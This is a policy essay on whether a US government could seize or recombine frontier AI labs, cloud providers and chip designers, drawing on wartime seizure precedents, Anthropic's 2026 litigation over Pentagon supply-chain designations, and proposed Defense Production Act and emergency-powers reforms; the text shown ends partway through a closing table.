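The United States entered the First World War in April 1917 with hundreds of separately owned railroads. Their presidents promised to run them as one continental system and set up a committee to do it, but the committee failed within months. War freight was sent to the eastern ports faster than ships could take it away, so loaded cars stood in the yards while shippers elsewhere were short of well over 100,000 cars. Officials gave out priority tags so freely that about 85% of the freight on part of the Pennsylvania Railroad had one.

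Competition was part of the problem, because a railroad that sent freight over a rival's emptier line lost the revenue. The law also discouraged cooperation. An 1887 act forbade railroads to pool their freight or earnings, and antitrust law made other joint action risky. In December 1917 the Interstate Commerce Commission told Congress that the railroads had to operate as one, which meant either relaxing those laws or putting the railroads under the president's control. Woodrow Wilson took control on December 28, using a power that Congress had included in a 1916 army funding law.

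William McAdoo, the Treasury secretary, then ran the railroads as a single network. Freight took the best open route, regardless of who owned the track, and shippers needed a permit before sending goods toward a congested port. In May 1918 McAdoo relieved the railroad presidents of their operating duties and appointed federal managers, mostly experienced railroad men.

Congress authorized the telephone takeover in July 1918, while telegraph workers were threatening to strike, and the government took control at the end of the month. There had been no comparable breakdown in telephone service. Albert Burleson, the postmaster general, had long wanted the Post Office to run the telephone and telegraph lines. AT&T already operated most of the telephone system, and Burleson left its managers in charge under a contract that protected its dividends. Clarence Mackay, the head of Postal Telegraph,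 a smaller telegraph company, resisted, and Burleson removed him in 1919.

| | Railroads | Telephones |
|---|---|---|
| Owners | Hundreds of companies | Mostly AT&T |
| Main reason for the takeover | Failure to coordinate war freight | Threatened telegraph strike and Burleson's wish for public control |
| Who ran them | Federal managers | AT&T's managers |
| Terms for the owners | Average operating income of the previous three years, about $900 million a year | Interest, dividends and a share of revenue |
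| Government's loss | About $1.1 billion | About $13 million |
| Length of control | 26 months | 12 months |

The government lost roughly $42 million a month on the railroads and $1 million on the telephones. Separate ownership explains only part of the difference. Railroads were a much larger industry. McAdoo also raised wages and held freight rates below costs, while Burleson let telephone charges rise.

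The railroads are the best American example of separate ownership obstructing a mobilization, because having separate owners helped delay a working national system for about eight months. But the owners wanted to help, and the delay gave Wilson a strong reason to take over all the railroads. A law that prevents AI companies from coordinating could similarly make a takeover more likely in an emergency. Congress could include an exception for emergencies, but the government could then use that exception to combine the companies without a takeover.

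Both industries returned to private ownership, under laws friendlier to mergers. In 1920 Congress told the Interstate Commerce Commission to plan the consolidation of the railroads into a limited number of systems, though the plan had little effect. In 1921 Congress let telephone companies merge with the commission's approval, despite antitrust law, and AT&T bought many of its competitors.

### Montgomery Ward and the coal mines

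Montgomery Ward, a large retailer and mail-order company, was the most famous business that the government seized during the Second World War. Its chairman, Sewell Avery, refused to obey a War Labor Board order to extend a union contract. In April 1944 the Commerce Department seized the company's Chicago operations, and two soldiers carried Avery out of his office in his chair.

The government left after two weeks, and Avery went on resisting. That December the Army seized the company's properties in seven cities. Many managers stayed loyal to Avery and helped the Army as little as they could. A judge ruled in January 1945 that the seizure law did not cover a retailer, but the Army stayed while the government appealed. The appeal succeeded in June, when a higher court read the word "production" broadly enough to include distribution. The government gave the properties back in October.

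Workers can limit what a seizure achieves. In May 1943 the government took over the coal mines to end a strike, but the miners walked out again in June, while the mines were still under government control. Congress then made it a crime to encourage a strike in a seized plant or mine, but even in wartime it expressly left individual workers free to quit.

Montgomery Ward's stores and the coal mines were much easier to run than a frontier lab because many people outside each company knew how to do the work. The government could therefore make some use of these businesses even when their managers resented the government. It had more trouble with the miners, whom it could not replace quickly.

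### What taking a lab would require

Congress authorized both of Wilson's takeovers, and a wartime law authorized many of the later seizures under Franklin Roosevelt. No current law clearly lets a president take over an AI lab, and the Supreme Court's 1952 ruling on the steel mills makes it risky to try without one. To use the seizure power in the Selective Service Act, officials would have to persuade a court that a lab counts as a "plant." The Montgomery Ward case suggests they might succeed, at least during a war.

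**Compensation.** The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property, usually the property's market value at the time. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That implies about 18 billion shares. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives a lower total for almost the same share price, probably because it counts fewer shares.

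The price of a government purchase would depend heavily on its date. Anthropic's shares traded above $110 on December 1, up from about $82 a week earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). With 18 billion shares, the cost of buying the company would have risen from about $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion in that week.

Taking one company in each layer would cost far more. Anthropic at $1.75 trillion, Microsoft at $3.8 trillion and Nvidia at $3.6 trillion would total $9.15 trillion, while the federal government spent about $7 trillion in fiscal year 2025. The government could rent the companies instead, as it did with the railroads, but the railroad formula, which used average income over three years, would not work for a young lab. Fortune reported in June that Anthropic was only then on pace for its first profitable quarter, so its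 three-year average would be close to zero or negative. A court would probably require rent based on the business's value.

The government could pay less by waiting for a crash. In an August article in The Guardian, summarized by InternetUA, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders suggested that the United States consider nationalizing OpenAI and Anthropic if investors decided that the companies were not viable. Officials could also push the price down with months of threats. Courts usually disregard a fall in value caused by the taking itself, but owners would find it harder to prove how much earlier threats had lowered the value.

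However, the Constitution does not require the government to pay in advance. A president could take a lab in a crisis and leave its owners to sue for compensation, which a later Congress might have to fund. The cost is therefore an argument against a planned purchase, but it would not reliably prevent an emergency seizure.

The government could copy a model's weights much faster than it could take over a company. It would probably have to pay for the copy, because the Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can be property protected by the Fifth Amendment. The amount would be hard to settle. A copy used only on secret military networks might cost the lab little, while one the government gave to a competitor could destroy much of the lab's value.

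**Computing and chips.** Anthropic relies more on rented cloud capacity, while OpenAI more often buys chips and servers directly, according to EconoTimes. A government that took over OpenAI would therefore get more hardware. If it took over Anthropic, it would get mostly leases, and would have to pay for them or compensate the suppliers. It could not seize TSMC's factories in Taiwan, and it would depend on TSMC for new chips while taking Anthropic shares from a TSMC affiliate.

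**Staff.** To keep the researchers, the government could offer them more money or restrict the visas of the foreign ones. It could not force them to stay without a system of compulsory service.

### Does the capability come with the company?

Hallard's 2026 essay, *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, makes the best-developed argument that it does not. Hallard, who spent a few years doing technical work at a frontier lab, assumes that a sufficiently determined government can get around the legal obstacles and asks what it would have afterwards.

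Hallard's answer rests on tacit knowledge, the skills people have but have not written down and perhaps could not. No lab has a fixed recipe for a leading model. Researchers decide which experiments to trust and notice when a training run has gone wrong, often without being able to explain fully why. They can move easily between labs because California does not enforce noncompete agreements. Many of the most important researchers are already rich, so money alone may not keep them.

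In Hallard's imagined case, the government first obtains a model the lab already has. That model soon becomes outdated, so officials demand newer ones, and then a version without the refusals the lab trained into its models. The lab complies, but the work takes twice as long as usual. Three or four senior people leave within a month, and their teams have to reorganize. Investors lower their valuation of the lab, which makes it harder to pay for computing. The government rescues the lab in return for board seats, and adds security clearances and more procedures. Customers leave as the models fall behind, and the government ends up controlling a company that no longer leads the field.

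Hallard presents this as a thought experiment, and some of it was out of date by late 2026. The financial stage depends on a lab that loses money and constantly needs to raise more, but Anthropic raised about $92 billion in its public offering despite months of conflict with the government. That is some evidence that political risk does not always deter investors, though few of them may have expected a seizure.

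A dispute at OpenAI in November 2023 supports Hallard's point about staff. The board used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Legal control was not enough to make the decision last, at least when the employees were united and had another employer ready to take them.

Meta's experience suggests that hiring leading researchers does not guarantee success either. Hallard notes that Meta recruited them from OpenAI and DeepMind, some for tens of millions of dollars, without regaining a place among the top American labs. Their knowledge may depend partly on the colleagues and systems around them. A government might therefore struggle to rebuild a lab with new staff, though researchers who leave a seized lab might not easily recreate it elsewhere.

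The main reply, which Hallard accepts as a serious possibility, is that labs are automating their own research. A lab that needs 200 irreplaceable researchers is hard to coerce, but if AI did most of the work and 15 executives ran the lab, a government could replace the executives or threaten them individually. The lab would then be much more like an ordinary military contractor. Hallard thinks the government may, over a longer period, wait until it can take control without damaging the lab.

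*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a report suggesting that AI had dramatically sped up Anthropic's development work, and similar but less alarming evidence from OpenAI. Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to more than $6.6 million in a year, according to EconoTimes, though sales can grow quickly without any change in how research is done. Neither fact shows that a lab could do without its best researchers. Still, the protection Hallard describes is probably weaker than it was in early 2026, and it will weaken further if AI systems learn to make the judgments that now depend on experienced people. A government that seized the weights of such a system could use it to do much of the research staff's work.

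A useful test would be to have an AI system run a full research program without the lab's senior researchers. If the resulting model matched the lab's normal work, a takeover could succeed even if those researchers resigned. Their threat to leave would still matter if the model was much worse. The result would matter little to a government content with the current model.

### How many takeovers a government would need

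A government could get a leading lab, a large cloud and a chip designer at once by taking over Google. If these were separate companies, it would have to take over both a lab and a cloud company, though it could leave the chip designer for later. Separation therefore raises the minimum number of takeovers from one to two, but each might be cheaper. For example, a government that wanted only Microsoft's data centers would not also have to pay for the company's office software and games.

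If a government seized one of four leading labs, dissatisfied staff could join the other three, and the technical lead might move with them. To prevent that, the government would have to take over or restrict all four. This protection depends on having several competing labs, which a law that only separated labs from cloud providers would not create.

Owning one layer can give a government a great deal of power over the others. In 1918 the government controlled the trains, so it could decide whose goods moved first without owning coal mines or steel mills. A government that owned the large cloud companies could likewise ration computing among separately owned labs and cut off any that refused its terms. Owning a chip designer would give it influence mainly over future growth. Owning a lab would give it a model and the rights of a cloud customer, but no power over the cloud company.

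However, the government might not need to own a cloud company. After taking over a lab, officials could use rated orders under the Defense Production Act to get the computing it needed. While that law is in force, one takeover could be enough, even in a fully separated industry.

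## Whether courts act in time

A company can sue over a government order, but the ruling may come too late, after the company has given in or the government has found another supplier. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled against a presidential seizure within eight weeks. Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon have taken much longer and have produced conflicting results.

### The steel seizure of 1952

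In April 1952, during the Korean War, steelworkers planned to strike over pay. President Harry Truman feared that a strike would leave the armed forces short of weapons. On April 8, hours before it was due to begin, he ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies' presidents stayed on to run them for the government.

The companies sued at once. The next day, one judge declined to step in, but another, David Pine, ruled against the seizure on April 29. An appeals court suspended Pine's order, and the Supreme Court took the case without waiting for that court's decision. On June 2, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the seizure was unlawful. Truman returned the mills, and the workers went on strike for about seven weeks.

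Justice Hugo Black's majority opinion held that a president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. The government admitted that it had not met the conditions of the laws that let a president take property, including the requisition power then in the Defense Production Act (DPA). In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected a power to seize plants in labor disputes. The opinion also held that being commander in chief did not entitle Truman to take private property to keep the mills working. The dissenters thought a president had to be able to keep production going in an emergency until Congress decided what to do.

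### Jackson's three categories

Courts now rely more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, which sorts presidential acts into three categories according to what Congress has said:

1. **Authorized.** Congress has approved the act, expressly or by implication. The president's power is at its greatest.
2. **Unaddressed.** Congress has neither approved nor forbidden the act. Jackson called this "a zone of twilight", in which the outcome depends on circumstances.
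3. **Forbidden.** The act conflicts with what Congress wants. The president can win only by showing that the Constitution grants a power that Congress cannot take away.

Jackson considered the steel seizure forbidden.

The Defense Production Act gives the president authority to issue orders, so a company challenging one would have to show that it went beyond the Act, perhaps with help from the major questions doctrine. A rated order for cloud computing would probably survive. A court might treat an order to surrender a lab's weights as forbidden, because Congress let the Act's requisition power lapse and later repealed it.

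When a directive has no statute behind it, Congress has at best not addressed the issue. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's ban on military contractors doing business with Anthropic is a recent example. A president has more freedom when telling agencies what to buy. Anthropic also argued that Donald Trump had exceeded his powers by ordering agencies to stop using Claude. This was its closest argument to *Youngstown*, and the judge rejected it despite ruling for Anthropic on almost everything else.

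A separation law would forbid a presidential order only if the order required something the law prohibited. If the president based such an order on the Defense Production Act, each side could cite an act of Congress. Judges would have to decide which act controlled, and they often prefer the more specific or more recent one.

### Anthropic's two lawsuits

Congress requires companies to challenge the two kinds of supply-chain designation in different courts, so Anthropic filed two cases on March 9, 2026. A federal district court in California heard its challenges to the designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252, the ban on business with contractors and Trump's order to agencies. The other case challenged the designation under 41 U.S.C. 4713, which only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, may review.

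On March 26, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued a preliminary injunction that blocked all the measures before her. The court later noted that the injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from moving to other suppliers. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency suspension of the injunction.

On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. It accepted that Anthropic had raised substantial questions and would probably suffer some losses it could never recover. But it described these as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", and gave more weight to the military's freedom to choose its AI suppliers during an active conflict. According to the order, listed in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket, there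 was also evidence that Anthropic's refusal had been good for its business. The court did agree to hear the case quickly.

On August 27, Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism. Officials had tied the punishment to Anthropic's "arrogance" and its statements to the press. The government also said it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have spared the company. She also found that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond, and that nothing showed Hegseth had considered milder measures, as the statute required.

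On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had ample support for treating Claude as a national security risk. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, Katsas and Rao had both doubted that the court could second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

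On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reported that former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials supported the request. Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. No decision on the request was known by early December.

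### Why the courts reached opposite results

The statutes define a supply-chain risk differently:

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
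| What it covers | National security systems | A wider range of information technology |
| Result | Lin struck down the designation | The D.C. Circuit upheld it |

Lin read section 3252 as aimed at hidden attacks, not open disagreements about contract terms. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with that conclusion but held that section 4713 requires no bad motive. The majority read the definition as depending on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On that reading, Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by training it to refuse certain tasks, even if the company's intentions are good.

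Henderson replied that "manipulate" appears in a list with words such as "sabotage" and should have a similar meaning. Otherwise, any supplier that openly enforced limits on its product could count as a security threat. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own statements pointed to a narrower purpose. The dissent seems more persuasive, because an ordinary software license also controls what a product may do. But "any person" is broader than "an adversary", and the majority had some reason to think Congress meant the two laws to differ.

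The wording explains only part of the disagreement, because both courts also considered free speech and due process. Lin thought the government was punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public, while the D.C. Circuit thought it was responding to Anthropic's refusal of an essential contract term. The courts also disagreed about urgency. The Pentagon sent Anthropic its supporting materials on March 19, after the designation, and Hegseth rejected the company's objections on June 3. The D.C. Circuit held that any error in the late notice was harmless, because Anthropic had by then made its case to Hegseth and lost. If that reasoning stands, officials can exclude a company before hearing its objections, at little legal risk.

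The courts also looked at different stages of the technology. The law firm Jones Walker had pointed out in the spring that the technical case for the section 4713 designation would fail if the D.C. Circuit agreed with Lin that Anthropic could not access a model once the Pentagon had it. The majority avoided this problem by looking at future versions, because the Pentagon would need updates and Anthropic would shape each one through training.

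### How long the rulings took

The table counts days from March 3, when Hegseth signed the formal designation.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announces its Pentagon agreement | Late February | Before the designation |
| Lin blocks the measures before her | March 26 | 23 |
| D.C. Circuit refuses to suspend the other designation | April 8 | 36 |
| Pentagon announces agreements with eight companies | May 1 | 59 |
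| Lin's final judgment | August 27 | 177 |
| Pentagon's deadline for removing Claude | Early September | About 182 |
| D.C. Circuit's decision | September 25 | 206 |

In the 1952 steel case, the Supreme Court ruled 55 days after the government seized the mills, even though the case had first passed through two other courts. The D.C. Circuit took 200 days to rule on Anthropic's petition, although it had agreed to expedite the case. Part of the delay came from repeated rounds of extra briefing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket. Hegseth's June decision also led to a second petition, which the court combined with the first. Courts can move faster, as the steel case shows, but that case involved a whole industry and a threatened strike in wartime, and a dispute with one supplier may seem less urgent.

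Anthropic could hold out partly because Lin blocked the ban on business with contractors within 27 days. A small lab with a few large customers might not have lasted that long. Anthropic also had the money to keep suing for months while the designation under section 4713 remained in force.

The Pentagon's access to AI was much less affected. It had OpenAI's agreement before Anthropic went to court, and its deadline for removing Claude passed about three weeks before the D.C. Circuit ruled. The slower work of replacing Claude could continue throughout the litigation. A complete victory could have protected Anthropic after its refusal, but it would not have stopped the Pentagon from replacing Claude, because Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

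In *Youngstown*, the government wanted particular mills, and a court could give them back. If officials seized a lab's weights, they could copy them within hours. Eight weeks later, a judge might order them to delete the copies, but would find it hard to check whether any remained on a classified network and could not undo what the model had already done. Short measures may also end before a court rules. The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, about as long as the 17 days the company had waited for its first injunction after suing.

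### How far judges should defer in wartime

The case for deference is that judges know less than military officials about what a weapon or intelligence system needs, and a mistaken injunction could cost lives. Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, thinks Lin gave too little weight to the military's needs, but accepts that courts can still review a decision when the government invokes national security. The D.C. Circuit also said that a dispute over Claude's use in an overseas military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work when needed.

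The opposing view is that officials can exaggerate a threat most easily when judges are reluctant to examine it. Lin examined the evidence and found that, before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in that operation. The Pentagon also kept using Claude and negotiating with the company, which makes the claim of an immediate danger hard to believe, though officials may still have wanted a more dependable supplier.

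The Supreme Court ruled against Truman during a war, so judges do not have to defer to the government in wartime. Deference is easiest to justify when the military is choosing its own suppliers under a statute, as in the D.C. Circuit case, and much harder when officials take over a private company or tell it which other companies it may deal with. A government that wanted to combine AI companies might therefore meet less resistance from judges by using contracts and exclusions than by seizing property.

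Deference early in a case can also matter as much as the final ruling. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation, which left it in force for another 170 days before the court decided whether it was lawful.

### Who has a reason to sue

A federal court will normally hear a case only from someone with standing, which means a real injury that the court can remedy. Anthropic had standing because it lost contracts. Its managers also did not have to protect a parent company's other government business. If Amazon had owned all of Anthropic, Amazon's executives would have had to weigh the lawsuit against their cloud contracts, and might have settled. Anthropic's independence therefore probably made a lawsuit more likely. But Apple, a large integrated company, also fought the government in court in 2016, so a company does not need this kind of independence to challenge the government.

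Separate ownership can create more than one possible plaintiff. Under the ban on business with contractors, Anthropic's suppliers risked losing a very large customer, which might have given them standing too, but none is known to have sued. Supporting briefs, such as the one from OpenAI and Google employees, cannot keep a case going if the company that brought it settles.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling may discourage future plaintiffs. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors could become more careful about publicizing disputes with the Pentagon. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the law could become a way to coerce suppliers, though CCIA had supported Anthropic in the case. Similarly, Henderson argued that whichever company replaces Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands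 or risk the same label.

A lawsuit is least likely when every company involved wants the arrangement. The steel companies sued because Truman had taken their mills. If a president ignored a separation law and let a cloud company buy a willing lab, neither company would have reason to sue. A rival might sue, but it would have to show that the merger had harmed it. By the time it won, the two companies might already have combined their staff and data centers.

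## Laws that could stop emergency powers from recombining the industry

A separation law restricts what companies may own, but it does not limit the powers Congress has given the president. Officials mostly rely on those powers when they want separate companies to act together, so some people would rather limit the powers themselves. Grabow complains that administrations of both parties have used the Defense Production Act (DPA) to subsidize favored industries while the definition of national defense kept expanding.

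This argument is strongest when the government compels a company to act. A ban on forced retraining would protect Google's lab as well as Anthropic, regardless of who owned the data centers, while a separation law would not affect a rated order for computing. But limits on the president's powers do little when a company is willing to cooperate, and they work only if someone invokes them. A lab whose parent sells cloud services to the Pentagon might never use its right to refuse an order.

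### What H.R. 7688 would change

The main proposal in Congress, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026 (H.R. 7688), would restrain the president in some ways and help in others.

| Subject | Current law | H.R. 7688 |
|---|---|---|
| Test for issuing orders | "Necessary or appropriate" | "Necessary" |
| Control over the general distribution of a material | Requires findings of scarcity and hardship | Also requires a declared emergency or disaster, and ends after one year, or 18 months with a report to Congress |
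| Maximum fine for disobeying an order | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Regulations that slow the purchase of critical technologies | No waiver in Title I | Officials may waive or revise them |
| Definition of national defense | Military, energy, homeland security, critical infrastructure and other programs | Adds public health emergencies |
| Shares bought under the Act | No explicit limit | The government's total holding must stay below 15% of the company |
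| Expiry of most powers | December 11, 2026 | September 30, 2031 |

The Congressional Research Service reads the emergency requirement as a limit on Title I generally. The wording of the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) seems narrower, because the requirement appears in the subsection on distributing materials in the civilian market. On that narrower reading, officials could still place a rated order for cloud computing without an emergency. Congress should add a sentence to settle the question, because rated orders are the easiest way to direct a cloud company.

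Presidents also have many emergencies to choose from. OpenOMB's budget record *Defense Production Act* shows that officials moved DPA money to the Energy Department in 2026. They cited determinations that Donald Trump made that April and an energy emergency he had declared 15 months earlier. Data centers use a lot of electricity, so officials could try to stretch the same emergency to cover them.

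The waiver clause could weaken a separation law if Congress left the details to an agency, because officials might waive the agency's rules on the ground that they slowed AI purchases. The clause covers only regulations, so a prohibition written into the statute would be safer.

The bill would improve oversight by requiring agencies to report every year on their use of the Act, including a list of actions under Title I. A public dashboard would show what each agency had done. At least a dozen agencies now use the Act's powers, while only two congressional committees have formal jurisdiction, according to The Conference Board, a business research group. But the bill would also create a subcommittee of officials on emerging technology and expand the volunteer reserve of industry experts. Both changes could make it easier for one office to run several companies.

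None of the main changes would tighten the rules on voluntary agreements between rivals. The 15% cap also would not have affected the government's stake in Intel, which was smaller and was bought with other funds. The cap was a response to deals like the one in 2025 in which the Pentagon used the Act to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company.

The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41 to 0 on April 15, 2026, but no senator had introduced a matching bill by mid-August. In June its sponsor, Warren Davidson of Ohio, tried to add it to the annual defense bill through the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). Gary Palmer of Alabama offered a competing amendment, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which would extend the Act to 2031 with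 no new limits. Neither amendment is known to have become part of the defense bill.

### The defense bill and military AI

By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The bill was still unfinished in November, when *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that companies hoped to use it to renew a cybersecurity law that expires on the same day as the DPA.

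Some of the defense bill's provisions would limit how the Pentagon uses AI. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* that Senator Mark Kelly added one to keep humans in authority over lethal force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) covers the committee's wider package. In *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) welcome the senators' efforts but find important gaps in the protection of civilians. In October, the Center for American Progress called for robust guardrails in the final bill in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

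Rules like these matter for recombination even though they don't mention ownership. The limits that Anthropic tried to keep applied only to Anthropic. If Congress prohibits a use, however, it stops being lawful under every "any lawful use" contract at once, and the Pentagon cannot get around the prohibition by finding a more willing supplier.

The defense bill may also restrict government shareholdings. The Senate committee's version would put guardrails on the Pentagon's direct equity investments, create an oversight board and require briefings (Williams 2026, *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon's use of ownership stakes in private companies*). A separate bipartisan Senate bill, pending since October, would have the Pentagon set reporting requirements and issue voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

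Two other proposals could bring AI companies closer together. Senators tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to the defense bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). An exemption might help rival labs cooperate on safety, but without an expiry date or active supervision it would have fewer safeguards than the DPA's voluntary agreements. Both versions of the bill would also make "government purpose rights" the default in contracts, as *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) notes in discussing the right to repair equipment. These rights generally let an agency share a supplier's technical data with other contractors for government work. If officials managed to apply them to a model's weights, they could give one lab's model to another company.

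### Emergencies that end unless Congress approves them

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 lets a president declare an emergency and renew it every year. Congress could at first end an emergency without the president's signature, but the Supreme Court ruled such votes unconstitutional in 1983. Since 1985, Congress has needed a joint resolution, which the president can veto. In 2019 both chambers voted to end the emergency that Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House voted 248 to 181 to override him, 38 votes short of the required two-thirds.

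Reformers want emergencies to end by default rather than continue. The ARTICLE ONE Act, which Senator Mike Lee introduced in 2019, would have let the president act immediately but ended the emergency after 30 days unless both chambers of Congress approved it. Committees in both chambers approved similar bills in 2024, but neither became law, and Congress is not known to have passed one since.

This reform alone would do little to limit the DPA, because officials can issue rated orders without an emergency. It would matter more if H.R. 7688 also passed, since some of the DPA's powers would then depend on a declaration. But Lee's bill exempts emergencies that rely only on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the 1977 sanctions law. Presidents have declared dozens of those, and any of them could satisfy H.R. 7688, which would accept any national emergency the president had declared.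 To make the two reforms work together, Congress would have to specify that only an emergency it had approved could support an order under the DPA.

### Prospects in the next Congress

If H.R. 7688 has not passed by early January 2027, the new Congress will have to start again. Democrats will control both chambers, which should help proposals to restrain Trump. But Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and a bill that only reformed emergency powers might fail as the 2019 resolution did.

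Congress has a better chance of limiting emergency powers if it attaches the limits to something the president needs. In December 2020 Trump vetoed the annual defense bill, and both chambers overrode the veto within ten days. The Defense Production Act gives Congress similar leverage because most of it expires unless Congress renews it. Extending the act to 2031 without new limits would give up that leverage for the rest of Trump's term.

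A short extension of the DPA would leave the decision to the new Congress. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reported that the administration wanted the next stopgap funding law to run to March 31, while some Democrats preferred February. If Congress extends the DPA in the same law, as it did in September, Democrats could demand limits in return for the next renewal. But they might not want to seem to be delaying weapons production, and a future Democratic president would probably want broad powers too.

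### Seven limits Congress could write

None of the bills above was written mainly to protect a separated AI industry. If Congress wanted to do that, it could choose from at least seven limits.

Congress could provide that no order under the DPA or any other emergency law can require or excuse a breach of the separation law, unless a new act of Congress overrides that law by name. This would stop a president from letting a favored cloud company absorb a lab during a crisis. It would also prevent companies from using the DPA's legal protection to escape the separation law's penalties. But the rule would protect only what the separation law covers, so if that law dealt only with ownership, a rated order would still be allowed. A frightened Congress could also suspend the law in a day, as Owen Brewster warned about the merger bill of 1950.

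Congress could ban orders that compel a lab to weaken its model's safeguards or to supply the model without its usual limits on use. This would settle the questions that the Pentagon's threat against Anthropic left open. The ban should still let officials demand stronger safeguards, because they may have good reason to, as they said they did with Fable 5. It would also have to cover threats, or officials could exclude a lab from contracts until it gave in. But it would not stop a lab from removing its safeguards willingly.

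Officials can now let a voluntary agreement between rivals run for five years before renewing it. Congress could cut that to 180 days, require the government to publish each agreement's purpose and the names of the companies, and deny the antitrust defense to any agreement it did not publish. Any permanent emergency office, like the single point of contact in the AT&T decree, would need the same time limit. However, the Pentagon can often coordinate companies through separate contracts, which need no antitrust defense, as it did with the eight agreements of May 2026.

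Requiring the government to buy from several suppliers would make it harder to build one favored company into a national monopoly. But it would also guarantee the government a substitute whenever one supplier refused, and the earlier calculation showed how much substitutes weaken a refusal. Congress could reduce this problem by forbidding the Pentagon to demand identical terms from every supplier. Some suppliers would then probably keep their own limits, though the government might still need only one willing supplier.

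Congress could bar the government from holding shares in more than one layer of the AI stack. The ban would have to name the government and cover warrants, golden shares and rights to appoint directors. H.R. 7688's cap would apply to each company separately, so the government could own 14% each of a chip designer, a cloud company and a lab. A ban across layers would prevent this, but officials could still gain influence through loans or threats.

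A law could suspend the most dangerous orders, such as those to hand over weights or change a model, as soon as a company challenges them in court. The court would then have 30 days to rule. This is the best answer to the problem of late rulings. The law should not cover ordinary rated orders, because agencies issue so many of them that suppliers could use automatic suspensions to delay almost anything. It also would not stop an order that a company is willing to follow, because that company would not sue.

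Finally, Congress could protect employees who report unlawful orders. Federal law already protects many employees of defense contractors who report violations connected with a contract. Congress could extend this protection to employees who work under a compulsory order, let them take classified information to designated members of Congress, and prevent officials from revoking their security clearances in retaliation. But very few employees may know about a secret program like SHAMROCK, especially if AI systems do most of the work.

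### One order with six parts

Suppose Congress has passed a separation law, and in 2028 a president orders six steps toward a single AI project for domestic surveillance. The president cites the emergency over foreign cyberattacks that Barack Obama declared in 2015 and later presidents have renewed. That emergency rests on the sanctions law, so Lee's reform would leave it in place.

| Part of the order | With H.R. 7688 alone | With the seven limits added |
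|---|---|---|
| A chip designer must sell half its GPUs to one cloud company for two years | Passes, but for 18 months at most | Passes, but for 18 months at most |
| The cloud company must reserve 100,000 GPUs for the project | Passes | Passes |
| A lab must supply its model without limits on surveillance | Contested, as now | Stops |
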